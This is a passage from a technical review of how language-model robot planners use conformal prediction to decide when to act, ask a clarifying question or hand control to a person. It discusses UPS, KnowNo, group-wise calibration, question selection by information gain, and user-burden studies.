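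Unsafe commands don't belong in this coverage calculation, because the robot should not take the action the user wants. They need their own large test set. If a robot carries out none of 300 unsafe commands, its true failure rate on similar commands is probably below 1%.

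## Calibrating the choice to act, ask or hand over

KnowNo's guarantee covers whether the right action is among the robot's options, but not whether the robot then responds in the right way. It also assumes that the robot can perform the action. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026, Jessie Yuan, Yilin Wu and Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon University try to extend the guarantee to the response. With their method, uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), a robot can carry out an action, ask what the user meant, or hand control to a person whose corrections then serve as training data.

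### From sampled movements to described outcomes

In KnowNo, a language model writes the options, whereas in UPS each option describes the predicted result of a movement the robot could make. A *base policy*, a network trained on human demonstrations, turns camera images into short stretches of arm motion, and its output varies from one run to the next. In one test, a green cup stands in front of two bins marked "clean" and "dirty". The demonstrations include both bins, so some of the policy's motions go left and others right.

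Before it moves, the robot samples ten possible motions. A *world model*, a network that predicts future camera images, predicts the result of the first stretch of each motion. The policy plans the next stretch from that image, and the two networks alternate until the grasp or placement is complete. A vision-language model then compares the last predicted image with pictures of successes and failures and describes the outcome in a sentence. The software merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds the option "none of the above".

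Another vision-language model, the *verifier*, scores how well each option fits the command. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a block that the robot has to insert into a tabletop:

| Command | Insertion fails | Back left hole | Back right hole | None of the above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the back left hole | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Insert the block on the left |
| Use the hole on my dominant-hand side | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.15 | Ask "left or right?" |
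| Use the front left hole | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.87 | Request a physical correction |

A high score for "none of the above" suggests that the robot's policy is *incapable*, meaning that it cannot produce the movement the user wants. But the score can also be high because too few motions were sampled. If the user wants the left bin and the policy reaches it in 20% of its motions, all ten samples will miss it about 11% of the time, and the robot will request a correction it doesn't need.

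### Weighting what the user might mean

Yuan and colleagues found that a verifier scoring the options directly was overconfident, especially when the command was ambiguous or no sample would work. They therefore split the scoring into three queries. The model lists intents $\theta$ that the user might have, gives each a probability, and scores every option $y$ as if that intent were certain. The final score is the weighted average:

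$$p(y \mid \text{command}) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \text{command})$$

Suppose the user asks for the hole on their dominant-hand side, but all ten samples go into the right hole. Direct scoring would strongly favour the right hole. Suppose instead that the options are scored separately for each handedness. With illustrative numbers, the right hole gets 0.9 and "none of the above" gets 0.1 if the user is right-handed, and the scores are reversed if the user is left-handed. If both are equally likely, each option averages 0.5, so the robot asks. It then makes the insertion if the answer is from a right-handed user, or requests a correction if the answer is from a left-handed user.

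The verifier writes these scores out as numbers, whereas KnowNo uses the model's token probabilities. When Yuan and colleagues tried token probabilities, the scores were often biased towards certain options and the results were worse.

### A guarantee for every valid option

KnowNo calibrates on the acceptable option with the highest score, so its set may hold the soup and omit the rice. UPS calibrates on the acceptable option with the *lowest* score. Like KnowNo, it scores a whole task by its worst step. If $x_i$ is the verifier's input at step $i$ and $\mathcal{Y}_i^*$ is the list of valid options there, the nonconformity score of a calibration task is

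$$\kappa = 1 - \min_i \min_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_i^*} p(y \mid x_i)$$

UPS then computes the threshold $\hat q$ and the prediction set $C(x_i)$ as KnowNo does. A new task from the same distribution has a score of at most $\hat q$ with probability $1-\epsilon$ or more. In that case even the lowest-scored valid option passes the cut-off, so all the others pass too:

$$P\big(\mathcal{Y}_i^* \subseteq C(x_i)\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

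This guarantee requires a lower cut-off than KnowNo's when the verifier favours one valid option over another. If the verifier gives the soup 0.80 and the rice 0.15, KnowNo's score is 0.20 and UPS's is 0.85. Enough cases like this would push the UPS cut-off down to 0.15, and clear commands would then bring in extra options. Commands with many valid options also lower the cut-off, since the options have to share the probability and four equally good mugs can get at most 0.25 each.

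Liang and colleagues had a similar aim when they calibrated introspective planning for complete lists of valid actions, but their procedure could keep several candidate lists. UPS produces a single set, which directly determines the response:

- If the set holds one described outcome, the robot carries out that motion.
- If it holds several options, the robot asks the user, rewrites the command with the answer and scores the options again.
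- If it holds only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movement.

Coverage limits some wrong responses. When the set contains every valid option, an ambiguous command puts at least two options in it, so the robot always asks a question. If such a set holds just one option, that option is the only valid one, so the robot is right to act or hand over. At 85% coverage, the robot therefore acts wrongly, hands over wrongly or skips a needed question in at most 15% of cases.

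The theorem sets no such limit on needless questions. A set that always held every option would have perfect coverage, but the robot would ask every time. The theorem also applies only to the original command. After a question, the rewritten command is a new input, and the calibration tasks contain no such follow-up checks. None of the three rules covers an empty set, which always counts as a miss.

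### How the tests were set up

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on one simulated task and two real ones. In simulation, an arm put a square nut on a peg with the nut's handle facing left or right. A real arm put a cup in a bin in one task and inserted a block into one of two holes in the other. Each task used 80 pairs of scenes and commands for calibration and 40 test cases, with a coverage target of 85%. Half of the commands, such as "move the cup to a bin", were ambiguous.

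They report that intent weighting with conformal calibration gave the best balance between coverage and questions asked on all three tasks, with at least 85% coverage. Asking the verifier to reason step by step before scoring often made it classify nearly every command as ambiguous, with clarification rates near 100%. Another calibrated method, which adds options in descending order of score, produced smaller sets but missed too many valid options on ambiguous commands.

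The calibration scores show why set size worked well here. All but three of the ambiguous cases scored between 0.5 and 0.7, so both valid options usually had a probability of at least 0.3. Most clear commands on the real robot scored below 0.2, which leaves a probability of less than 0.2 for all the wrong options together. A probability cut-off between 0.2 and 0.3 therefore usually keeps two options for ambiguous commands and one for clear ones. This gap might not exist in a kitchen with more objects and more valid choices.

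With 80 calibration cases, the threshold for 85% coverage is the 69th smallest score. The true coverage could easily be anywhere from about 77% to 92%, depending on which cases were drawn. To limit the risk of true coverage falling below 85% to 1%, as KnowNo does, the threshold would have to be the 76th smallest score. The test sets are too small to narrow down the true coverage, since a method that covers 85% of cases overall could plausibly cover anywhere from 29 to 38 of 40 test cases.

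The incapable cases are even rarer. In simulation, only five of the 20 clear test commands lacked a suitable placement among the samples. Even if the robot recognised all five, its true detection rate could be as low as 55%. For the real tasks, the test and calibration commands came from the same list of sentences, so those tests don't show how the method handles new wording.

### Success rates and wrong actions

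The next table gives the success rates from the bar charts in the conference version, each based on 20 trials. Forewarn, an earlier method, also samples motions and describes their outcomes, but it takes the option the verifier ranks highest, without calibration. HG-DAgger has a person watch the robot and step in whenever they see fit. EnsembleDAgger asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree. Both DAgger methods train on the resulting corrections.

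| Method | Simulation, clear / ambiguous | Cup, clear / ambiguous | Block, clear / ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 45% / 25% | 35% / 35% | 30% / 30% |
| EnsembleDAgger with training | 45% / 30% | 40% / 50% | 30% / 35% |
| HG-DAgger with training | 60% / 45% | 50% / 55% | 30% / 40% |
| Forewarn | 65% / 25% | 80% / 50% | 65% / 40% |
| UPS with questions | 60% / 55% | 85% / 65% | 70% / 55% |
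| UPS with questions and training | 70% / 65% | 90% / 80% | 75% / 70% |

Questions raised the success rate on ambiguous cup commands from 50% to 65%, which is only three more successes in 20 trials. A single comparison this small is weak evidence, but over all three tasks UPS succeeded on 35 of 60 ambiguous commands and Forewarn on 23, a gap that chance would rarely produce. On clear commands, UPS succeeded 43 times and Forewarn 42. We would expect these results if questions help with ambiguous commands and do little harm on clear ones.

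Yuan and colleagues take the robot's 85% success rate across all cup trials after training as support for the theorem. But the theorem is about valid options in the set, not completed tasks, and the success rate excludes justified requests for help. A better check is the share of trials that ended in either the right action or a justified request. According to the preprint's appendix, this was 36 of 40 cup trials before training and 34 of 40 afterwards. In simulation, it was 32 and then 33. These results are close to the 85% target but cannot confirm it.

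Training raised the number of successful cup trials from 30 to 34, but it also raised wrong actions from three to six. The robot had stopped handing over, even when it still needed help. In simulation, wrong actions fell from six to four, so the increase in the cup trials may be due to chance. An engineer who retrains a policy should still track wrong actions as well as successes, because the success rate alone would not reveal such an increase.

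### How much human effort it saves

When a person corrects the robot, a small *residual policy* learns the difference between the person's movement and the base policy's. Another network learns when to apply the correction. The robot then corrects half of its sampled motions and leaves the rest unchanged, so that it keeps its existing skills. This changes the mix of motions, so the engineers also have to recalibrate the verifier.

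Yuan and colleagues measured effort as the share of a task's time steps in which a person controlled the arm, averaged over 40 trials. They counted each question as one step.

| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Simulation | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The advantage over EnsembleDAgger is clear. EnsembleDAgger's policies can disagree about how to grasp a cup even when every version would work, so it requests help over harmless differences. The advantage over HG-DAgger is small on the block task, and on the cup task it depends on how many steps a question counts as. If a task had 100 steps and the robot asked one question in half of the trials, counting each question as ten steps would raise the cup figure from 0.06 to about 0.105. However, HG-DAgger needs someone to watch every trial, and the measure leaves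 out that effort.

The success rates don't show how much better the UPS corrections were as training data, either, because UPS also filters its motions through the verifier and the two DAgger methods do not. Forewarn reached 80% on clear cup commands without any corrections, so much of UPS's lead over HG-DAgger comes from choosing among samples.

### Does the set separate the causes?

Yuan and colleagues say that UPS can distinguish confident, ambiguous and incapable cases. Their tests support this when the verifier can interpret the command. But UPS treats every set with several options as an unclear command, so the robot also asks a question when the verifier lacks knowledge about metal in microwaves, as with KnowNo. The prompt used to generate the question even describes the instruction as ambiguous.

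The experiments largely avoided this problem by supplying the missing knowledge. Some clear commands in the simulated task required reasoning, such as a command to rotate the nut a quarter turn counterclockwise before putting it on the peg. The prompt for scoring intents included the fact that this rotation makes the handle face left, and an instruction to treat left-handed and right-handed users as equally likely. An engineer could test whether the method separates ambiguous commands from planner ignorance by removing the fact about rotation. If the robot then started asking "left or right?" about counterclockwise turns, those questions would come from the planner's lack of knowledge.

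UPS already computes the intent probabilities and the option scores under each intent, which are the inputs to the entropy split described earlier, but it averages them before calibration. Keeping them separate could show whether the verifier's uncertainty is about what the user wants or about which outcome satisfies a known wish. This would not help if a model that lacked the relevant knowledge listed "heat the metal bowl" as a plausible intent.

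Some of the "ambiguous" commands also needed no clarification from the user, such as "move the cup into any bin so the table is usable". Both bins are valid, so the guarantee requires the set to include both, and the robot asks which bin to use even though the user has already said that any bin will do.

"None of the above" also has more than one cause. The policy may lack a skill that a person can demonstrate, or the tabletop may have no front left hole, in which case no demonstration will help. UPS has no response for an unsafe request, so, like KnowNo, it counts a harmful action as correct if the user asked for it.

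All of this assumes the descriptions are right. If the world model predicts that the cup will land upright and it tips over, the robot can choose the "correct" option and still fail. If descriptions were wrong in 10% of cases, 85% coverage would ensure a good real outcome in only 75%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower success in simulation and on the block task to the difficulty of predicting precise contact between objects.

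### When an average hides the ambiguous commands

Suppose 60% of commands are clear and the prediction set covers all of them, but it covers only 62.5% of the unclear ones. Average coverage is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 62.5% = 85%, so the robot meets its target even though the prediction set fails to cover more than a third of the unclear commands, where the guarantee matters most.

UPS's calibration data suggest the same pattern. The 85% threshold leaves 11 of the 80 scores above it, and these count as misses. Ambiguous cases cannot score below 0.5, while all but three of the clear and incapable cases did, so at least eight of the 11 misses are ambiguous cases. Unless scores tie at the threshold, coverage in the calibration set is at most 80% for ambiguous commands and at least 92% for the others.

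*Group-wise* calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, gives each kind of case its own threshold. The engineer sorts the calibration cases into groups that don't overlap and computes

$$\hat q_g = \text{the } \lceil (N_g+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil\text{-th smallest score among the } N_g \text{ cases in group } g$$

Each new case uses its own group's threshold, so coverage holds on average within each group. Engineers settle for groups chosen in advance because, as *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) explains, coverage for every individual input is impossible without assumptions about the data.

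Small groups make the thresholds unstable. At a target of 85%, a group needs at least six cases to have a usable threshold. The earlier calibration with 19 cases had only four ambiguous ones, so their threshold would have to be the fifth smallest of four scores. Because there is no fifth score, the robot would have to keep every option. The simulated UPS task had nine incapable placements among its calibration cases, and the threshold for that group would be the largest of the nine scores.

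### The robot does not know the group

People can label a calibration case as ambiguous because they know which actions are valid, but the robot is still trying to find that out at run time. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025), which studies sequential predictions, states that the method must be able to determine group membership when it makes the prediction.

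Grouping cases by their answer partly avoids this problem. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes groups that depend on the answer as well as the input. The method then tests each possible answer against the cases in that answer's group. For a robot, a possible answer would be a complete list of valid actions. Lists with one action would form the clear group, and longer lists would form the ambiguous group.

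Suppose a list's score is one minus the lowest probability among its options, as in UPS, and the thresholds are 0.30 for one-action lists and 0.60 for two-action lists.

| Planner's probabilities | Score of the one-action list | Score of the two-action list | List kept | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic 0.93, metal 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.97 | Plastic | Heat the plastic bowl |
| Soup 0.55, rice 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Soup or rice | Ask |
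| Plastic 0.44, metal 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.59 | Plastic or metal | Ask |

The first two responses are right, and coverage holds separately for commands that are truly clear and truly ambiguous. The last row, planner ignorance, falls in the clear group because its correct list has one action, so the method counts the lost list as one of that group's permitted misses. Grouping by valid actions can protect ambiguous commands, but it cannot identify ignorance, because the correct answer does not depend on what the planner knows. Yuan and colleagues do not test this kind of grouping.

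More commonly, an engineer would train a *router*, a classifier that predicts the group from the command and the scene. Calibrating on its predictions gives a valid guarantee if the router was trained on other data and fixed before calibration. The guarantee then applies to the commands that the router classifies as ambiguous, which may not be the ones that are actually ambiguous. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces the assignment to a single group with fractional membership, for groups that can't be observed directly. A command could count as 70% ambiguous, for example, because seven of ten people would ask about it. That guarantee needs an extra condition linking the membership values to the scores.

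### Routing errors and late filters

Take 1,000 commands, 600 clear and 400 ambiguous. Each group's own threshold covers 90% of its commands, but the router sends 50 of the ambiguous ones to the threshold for clear commands. In the worst case, the sets miss 100 commands that would be missed anyway and all 50 of the misrouted ones. So a routing error of 5% and coverage of 90% ensure only 85% overall:

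$$P(\text{right route and covered}) \ge 1 - 0.05 - 0.10 = 0.85$$

In the worst case, 90 of the 400 ambiguous commands are misses, which is 77.5% coverage. The overall routing error is a poor guide to coverage on ambiguous commands, so the engineer should measure how often the router mistakes them for clear ones.

If the engineer calibrates on the predicted groups instead, the sets keep 90% coverage in each predicted group and overall. But the 650 commands that the router labels clear can have 65 misses, which could include all 50 misrouted commands. The chance that both the route and the set are right is again only guaranteed to be at least 85%, which matters if the route determines whether the robot asks or acts.

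These calculations also assume that the 5% error rate is known exactly. If it was estimated from five errors in 100 test commands, the true rate could be about 11%, which would lower the guarantee to 79%.

A router that can mark a request as uncertain makes fewer unflagged mistakes. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) calibrates the labels "ambiguous" and "clear" themselves. Of 60 ambiguous requests, the system resolved 35 correctly, failed on nine and marked 16 as uncertain. A kitchen robot could use the more permissive of the two thresholds when its router is uncertain, though it would then ask some needless questions.

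Derner tests a related rule that uses a set of conditions (clear, ambiguous, infeasible, unsafe) instead of actions. If the set contains only one condition, the robot does what that condition calls for. It refuses if the set contains only "infeasible" and "unsafe", and otherwise asks. He objects that conformal guarantees concern sets, not the consequences of the robot's actions. With his penalties, a robot choosing between "clear" and "ambiguous" should act when the probability of "clear" is above 5/6. If the alternative is "unsafe", the probability must be above 18/19. Under a single coverage level, both mistakes count equally. However, his approach needs accurate probabilities for the conditions, and those have no coverage guarantee.

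A filter added after calibration can break any of these guarantees. A guarantee that the set contains every valid option is the easiest to break, because losing one option is enough. If the filter removes each valid option 4% of the time, independently, it removes at least one from 7.8% of sets with two valid options and 15% of sets with four. An 85% guarantee for commands with two valid options would drop to about 77%. Calibrating with the filter in place, as described earlier, prevents this unless the filter's errors alone reach the allowed error rate.

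## Choosing and wording the question

A robot that has decided to ask for help must still choose what to ask and whom. "Which bowl?" is a good question when the user has a bowl of soup and a bowl of rice. If one bowl is plastic and the other metal, the user can't tell from that question which fact the robot needs.

### Matching the question to the cause

The right question depends on where the missing information is, and the robot can often get it without asking anyone.

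| What the robot doesn't know | Where the answer is | What to try first | What to ask if that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which food the user wants | With the user | Ask | "The soup or the rice?" |
| Whether metal can go in a microwave | In common knowledge | Consult the manual or another source | "Can metal go in this microwave?" |
| Whether this bowl is microwave-safe | On the underside of the bowl | Turn the bowl over and look | "Is this bowl microwave-safe?" |
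| Whether a drawer is locked | In the scene | Pull the handle gently | "Is this drawer locked?" |

Unlike "Left or right?", the question "Is this bowl microwave-safe?" shows the user what depends on the answer. It also lets the user say "I don't know", in which case the robot should treat the bowl as unsafe. The robot can store the answer for next time, whereas a preference, such as wanting soup, may change.

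Some planners already have such alternatives. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026), the robot can drive to an object, move whatever hides it and have a vision-language model answer a question about it, such as whether a barrel holds something hazardous. When more than one object passes its threshold, the planner in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) can compare sizes or distances, pick at random or ask the person. A random pick suits only interchangeable objects, so the robot needs the diagnosis before it chooses an option.

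### Coke, Sprite or apple?

Given the set of Coke, Sprite and an apple from Liang and colleagues, the robot asks a user who wants a soda, "Coke, Sprite or apple?" Asking "Coke or Sprite?" would give the same success and help rates. Including the apple only wastes a little of the user's attention, but in another set the option that doesn't belong could be something riskier, such as a metal bowl.

Such options are common. On the Safe Mobile Manipulation test, KnowNo succeeded about as often as a plain prompt for the valid options, but 51.0% of its sets contained an option that didn't fit the command, compared with 11.5% for the plain prompt. KnowNo asked for help in 155 of the 200 cases, so at least 57 of its questions, more than a third, involved such an option.

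### Listing the options or explaining the doubt

The simplest question lists the options in the prediction set. It needs no further reasoning, but it repeats every mistake in the set and becomes tedious when the set is large. The list should end with "or something else?", since calibration may have dropped the option the user wants.

An engineer can instead prompt a language model to write the question from a stated reason, as CLARA does. The question can be shorter and more natural than a list. However, if the planner misclassifies its own lack of knowledge as an unclear command, the stated reason will be wrong, and the robot will ask about the user's wishes instead of the missing knowledge. An engineer could compare these questions with AmbiK's reference questions, but AmbiK's experiments don't score the questions robots write.

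A specific question is usually better than "please say that again". *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) cites work by Doğan and colleagues in which robots did better by asking about the specific difficulty ("is the object you want to the left of X?") than by asking for the command to be reworded.

Research on wording requests began well before language-model planners. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (2014), Tellex and colleagues had the robot choose the request most likely to make a person take the action it needed. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) explains that the fullest version of this method modelled both the surroundings and how the listener would understand the words, so the robot preferred a longer description when a short one fitted several objects. The 2026 paper adds that listeners differ in what they know about the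 scene and the robot. A person in another room, for example, may be unable to say whether "the bowl on the left" is microwave-safe.

### Information gain with two mugs and two cups

*Expected information gain* is a way to compare possible questions. It is the entropy of the options before the question, minus the average entropy that remains after the answer:

$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = H(Y) - \sum_a p(a)\, H(Y \mid a)$$

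Here $Y$ is the option the user wants, and $p(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ to question $q$.

Suppose a user asks for something to drink from, and the planner's probabilities are 0.4 for a ceramic mug, 0.4 for a glass mug, 0.1 for a plastic cup and 0.1 for a metal cup. The entropy is 1.72 bits. If the robot asks "mug or cup?", either answer leaves two equally likely objects, which is 1 bit of entropy, so the gain is 0.72 bits. If it asks "the ceramic one?", a "yes" leaves no uncertainty and a "no" leaves 1.25 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 bits, so the gain is 0.97 bits.

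The last column shows how often the robot would bring the right object if it acted on its best guess after hearing the answer. Without asking a question, it would be right 40% of the time.

| Question | Probabilities of the answers | Information gain | Right object afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mug or cup?" | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.72 bits | 50% |
| "The ceramic one?" | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 80% |
| "One from the left shelf?" (ceramic mug and plastic cup) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 80% |
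| "Ceramic, glass or something else?" | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.52 bits | 90% |
| "Ceramic, glass, plastic or metal?" | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.72 bits | 100% |

The full list always has the highest information gain if the user answers correctly, so a robot that only maximised information would read out every option. Among the yes-or-no questions, "the ceramic one?" is better than "mug or cup?" by more than the difference in gain indicates if the robot can ask only once.

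The ranking also depends on how likely each object is. If all four were equally likely, asking "mug or cup?" would gain 1 bit of information and asking "the ceramic one?" only 0.81 bits.

Information gain doesn't measure whether the user is the right person to ask. A question of fact, such as "plastic or metal?", can yield as much information as a question about what the user wants, such as "soup or rice?" Invalid options also distort the calculation. Suppose the user has asked for a soda, but the robot still treats Coke, Sprite and the apple as equally likely. "Do you want a drink?" then yields 0.92 bits, as much as "do you want the Coke?", even though the user has already answered it. The robot should therefore settle questions of fact and remove invalid options before it calculates the gain.

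### Does calculating the gain help?

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models ask better questions when a program does this calculation. The model writes a sample of possible solutions and a few candidate questions, then answers each question for each solution. The program picks the question whose answers split the sample most evenly. It treats the solutions as equally likely because the model's preferences may differ from the user's.

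In one test, the model could ask ten yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. It then ranked ten guesses, and scored 10 if the right animal was first and 0 if the animal was missing. The table gives averages over 15 animals, with five runs per animal.

| How the model's question was chosen | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes one question | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
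| Model picks from five | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Highest gain, using the model's probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Highest gain, with equal probabilities | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |

Calculating the gain with equal probabilities worked best for all three models, though its lead with GPT-4o mini was small. Using the model's own probabilities was worse than letting GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama write a single question. The mug example may therefore be unreliable, because it uses the planner's own probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. An engineer with records of users' past choices could use those frequencies instead.

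Kobalczyk and colleagues also had models write short programs after four true-or-false questions about what the program should do. On simple benchmark problems, calculating the gain raised the share of correct programs from 70.8% to 85.6% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only from 79.6% to 81.5% with GPT-4o mini. They conclude that more capable models benefit less. On harder problems, however, GPT-4o mini improved more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, by 12.4 percentage points compared with 8.9.

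The most informative question may be hard to answer. KnowNo assumes a truthful helper, but even a truthful user can misremember the pattern on a cup. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, had 1,200 people look at everyday objects, then rank features such as colour, shape and printed text by how memorable and useful they were. Their robot calculates the information gain for each feature and uses the ranking to break ties. It identified the target in 88.5% of cases in an evaluation that was based on 120 university scenes and tested only the first question. The evaluation excluded objects that the vision-language model failed to detect, so a complete robot would probably do worse. Since the ranking only breaks ties, the robot will still choose a hard question over an easy one if the hard one has a slightly higher information gain.

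Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ProCompNav*, compared yes-or-no questions with open ones for a simulated robot that had to find a particular object, such as one of several cabinets, in an unfamiliar building. Their robot first collects candidates, then repeatedly asks about a feature that only some of them have. A vision-language model with a picture of the target answered in place of a human user. The table shows the results for one of the three test sets.

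| Method | Success rate | Questions | Length of all replies (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, judging each object as the robot finds it | 10.5% | 1.2 | 109.5 |
| Open questions about a pool of candidates | 17.5% | 4.1 | 460.2 |
| Yes-or-no questions that split the pool | 23.7% | 2.2 | 4.2 |

The robot that used yes-or-no questions asked almost twice as many questions as the one that judged each object separately, but the user had to say far less. The number of questions alone is therefore a poor measure of the user's effort. All the success rates are low, probably in part because the robot had to find the object before it could ask about it.

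### Training a model to ask

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from rewards. The robot has to fetch one particular object after a command such as "bring the cup and place it on the coffee table". It can ask about an object's appearance, location or size, and a language model that knows the target answers yes or no. Another language model works out which questions would help, and the robot earns a reward for asking them.

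They trained a small vision-language model this way and compared it with GPT-4o and with the same model trained on example solutions. The "harder" tasks need more questions than the training tasks. The question ratio is the number of questions asked divided by the minimum needed.

| Planner | Information about the home | Success, new homes | Question ratio | Success, harder tasks | Question ratio |
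|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with examples | Complete text description | 96.2% | 2.3 | 94.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o with examples | Text description of what it has explored | 61.8% | 3.2 | 49.2% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | Camera images | 25.2% | 1.9 | 19.8% | 1.1 |
| Small model, example solutions | Camera images | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
| Small model, reinforcement learning | Camera images | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |

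The trained model beat the best planner that lacked a complete description by 28 percentage points in new homes and 16 on harder tasks. The abstract gives 40.3 and 19.1, which don't match these results. The reward for useful questions was essential. With a reward only for finishing the task, the robot never asked a question and never succeeded. Adding rewards for intermediate steps raised its success rate in new homes to 34.9%.

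The higher success came with many unnecessary questions. Ramrakhya and colleagues also report an efficiency score, which gives a successful robot full marks for asking the minimum number of questions and half marks if it is one question off. On the harder tasks, the trained model scored 32.4% and GPT-4o with a partial description scored 32.2%. Every task needed at least one question, so the tests can't show whether the robot would ask questions when the command was clear. The rewards also depend only on which object the user wants, so the robot doesn't learn from them to look up a fact about metal.

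Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask-to-Clarify*, combined asking questions with controlling a real robot arm. They first trained a small vision-language model on 1,150 artificial dialogues, then froze it and trained a separate network to produce the movements. Any further training of the language model on movements erased its ability to hold the dialogue. Special output symbols determine whether the robot asks, acts or rejects the request, for example because the object is missing.

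The robot had 20 trials on each of 11 tasks, such as putting "the fruit" on a plate when the user wanted a particular fruit. It succeeded in 82.7% of trials. A much larger language model that clarified the command and passed it to π0, an existing movement policy, succeeded in 78.2%, and π0 alone succeeded in 79.1% when given clear commands from the start. With 220 trials per method, these differences could be due to chance. Lin and colleagues' robot had nearly the same success rate with clear commands as with ambiguous ones, so needing the dialogue had little effect on its success. They don't report how many needless questions it asked. Some of the commands may not be ambiguous, since a robot could obey "stack the blocks together" by putting either block on top.

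Training also helped in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), which uses dialogues about identifying the object a person means. The best of six prompted methods reached 79% accuracy when one question was enough, but about 40% when two or three were necessary. A model fine-tuned on examples reached 99.6% for one question, 95.1% for two and 72.9% for three.

### What questions cost the user

People don't always mind being asked. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a user study of a text-based assistant, people rated their satisfaction at 5.3 on average with clarifying questions and 4.9 without them. They also felt the assistant understood their needs better, and they rated the questions' usefulness at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10. They moderately agreed that being asked made them trust the final response more, but three direct measures of trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. Someone who is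 already typing to an assistant is easier to interrupt than someone who is cooking.

The timing of a question matters. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which interruptions during a task caused more delay, errors, discomfort and anxiety than interruptions at natural breaks. It also describes a study by Mannem and colleagues in which the timing and content of a robot's questions, and how close the robot stood, all affected people's work. Users gave lower usability ratings to robots that interrupted them. In user studies by Kwon and colleagues, people preferred being asked several questions together to being asked throughout the robot's search, and preferred yes-or-no questions to open ones.

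Short questions become a burden when there are too many of them. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) compared ways for people with paralysis to tell an assistive robot how it should behave. Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 questions, and describing their preferences freely was less of a burden on every scale of a standard workload questionnaire. A robot that needs one detail can ask "the ceramic one?", but a robot that is learning a new user's habits should probably let the user describe them freely.

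A general workload score may not show which part of a question is the problem. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of people teaching household robots about their belongings, adds questions about working out what the robot still lacks and about recalling how they handled an object. It also asks participants how they experienced questions during and after tidying. An engineer could use similar items to check whether a fact question, such as the one about the bowl, takes more effort than a question about preferences.

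### Planning again after the answer

The user's answer can also help identify the cause of the original uncertainty. The robot adds the answer to the command and plans again with the same scene. If the answer makes clear what the user wants but several options remain, the planner's lack of knowledge is the more likely cause. In the entropy split described earlier, the answer removes the part due to ambiguity, and the rest comes from the planner's lack of knowledge.

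Suppose the counter holds a plastic bowl of rice, a plastic bowl of soup and a metal bowl of the same soup. The user says "heat some food in the microwave", and all three bowls are in the set. The robot asks "soup or rice?", and the user says "soup".

| Set after the answer | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Soup in the plastic bowl | Only the choice of food was unclear | Heat it |
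| Both bowls of soup | The planner lacks a fact about metal | Look the fact up or ask about the bowl |
| All three bowls | The planner ignored the answer | Check how it uses answers |
| Neither bowl of soup | The planner misread the answer or lost a valid option | Generate the options again |

The wording of the question affects the test. If the robot had asked "which bowl?" and the user had pointed to the plastic one with the soup, only that bowl would have remained an option, even if the planner knew nothing about metal. Kobalczyk and colleagues note a similar effect in programming, where answers can lead a model to the right solution even though the original task was clear. A single remaining option is therefore weak evidence of ambiguity. The test is more informative when the answer states the user's goal and leaves the planner to work out the action.

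Several options can also remain after the user answers even if the planner isn't missing any knowledge. If the user answers "the usual", the command is still ambiguous. If the user answers "a mug" and there are two mugs, the robot may need to ask another question, unless the user doesn't care which one it brings. The robot should therefore check that the answer makes clear what the user wants before concluding that the planner lacks knowledge. Ideally, a separate model should check this, since a planner that lacks a fact may also misjudge whether the answer was clear.

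A planner may also fail to use the answer. An engineer can test for this by rerunning the planner with the opposite answer. If "soup" and "rice" produce the same set of options, those options provide little evidence about metal. ProCompNav reduces this risk by removing every candidate inconsistent with the reply, instead of relying on a language model to take the reply into account. If the user says "no" and no candidates remain, the robot concludes that it may not have found the target yet and resumes its search.

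Finally, the cut-off may be too low for the longer command if the calibration set has no commands with answers added, as with UPS. A needless option can then remain even though the planner has understood everything. Before relying on the test, an engineer should try it on labelled cases, including some with vague answers and some in which the planner lacks a known fact.

### When to stop asking

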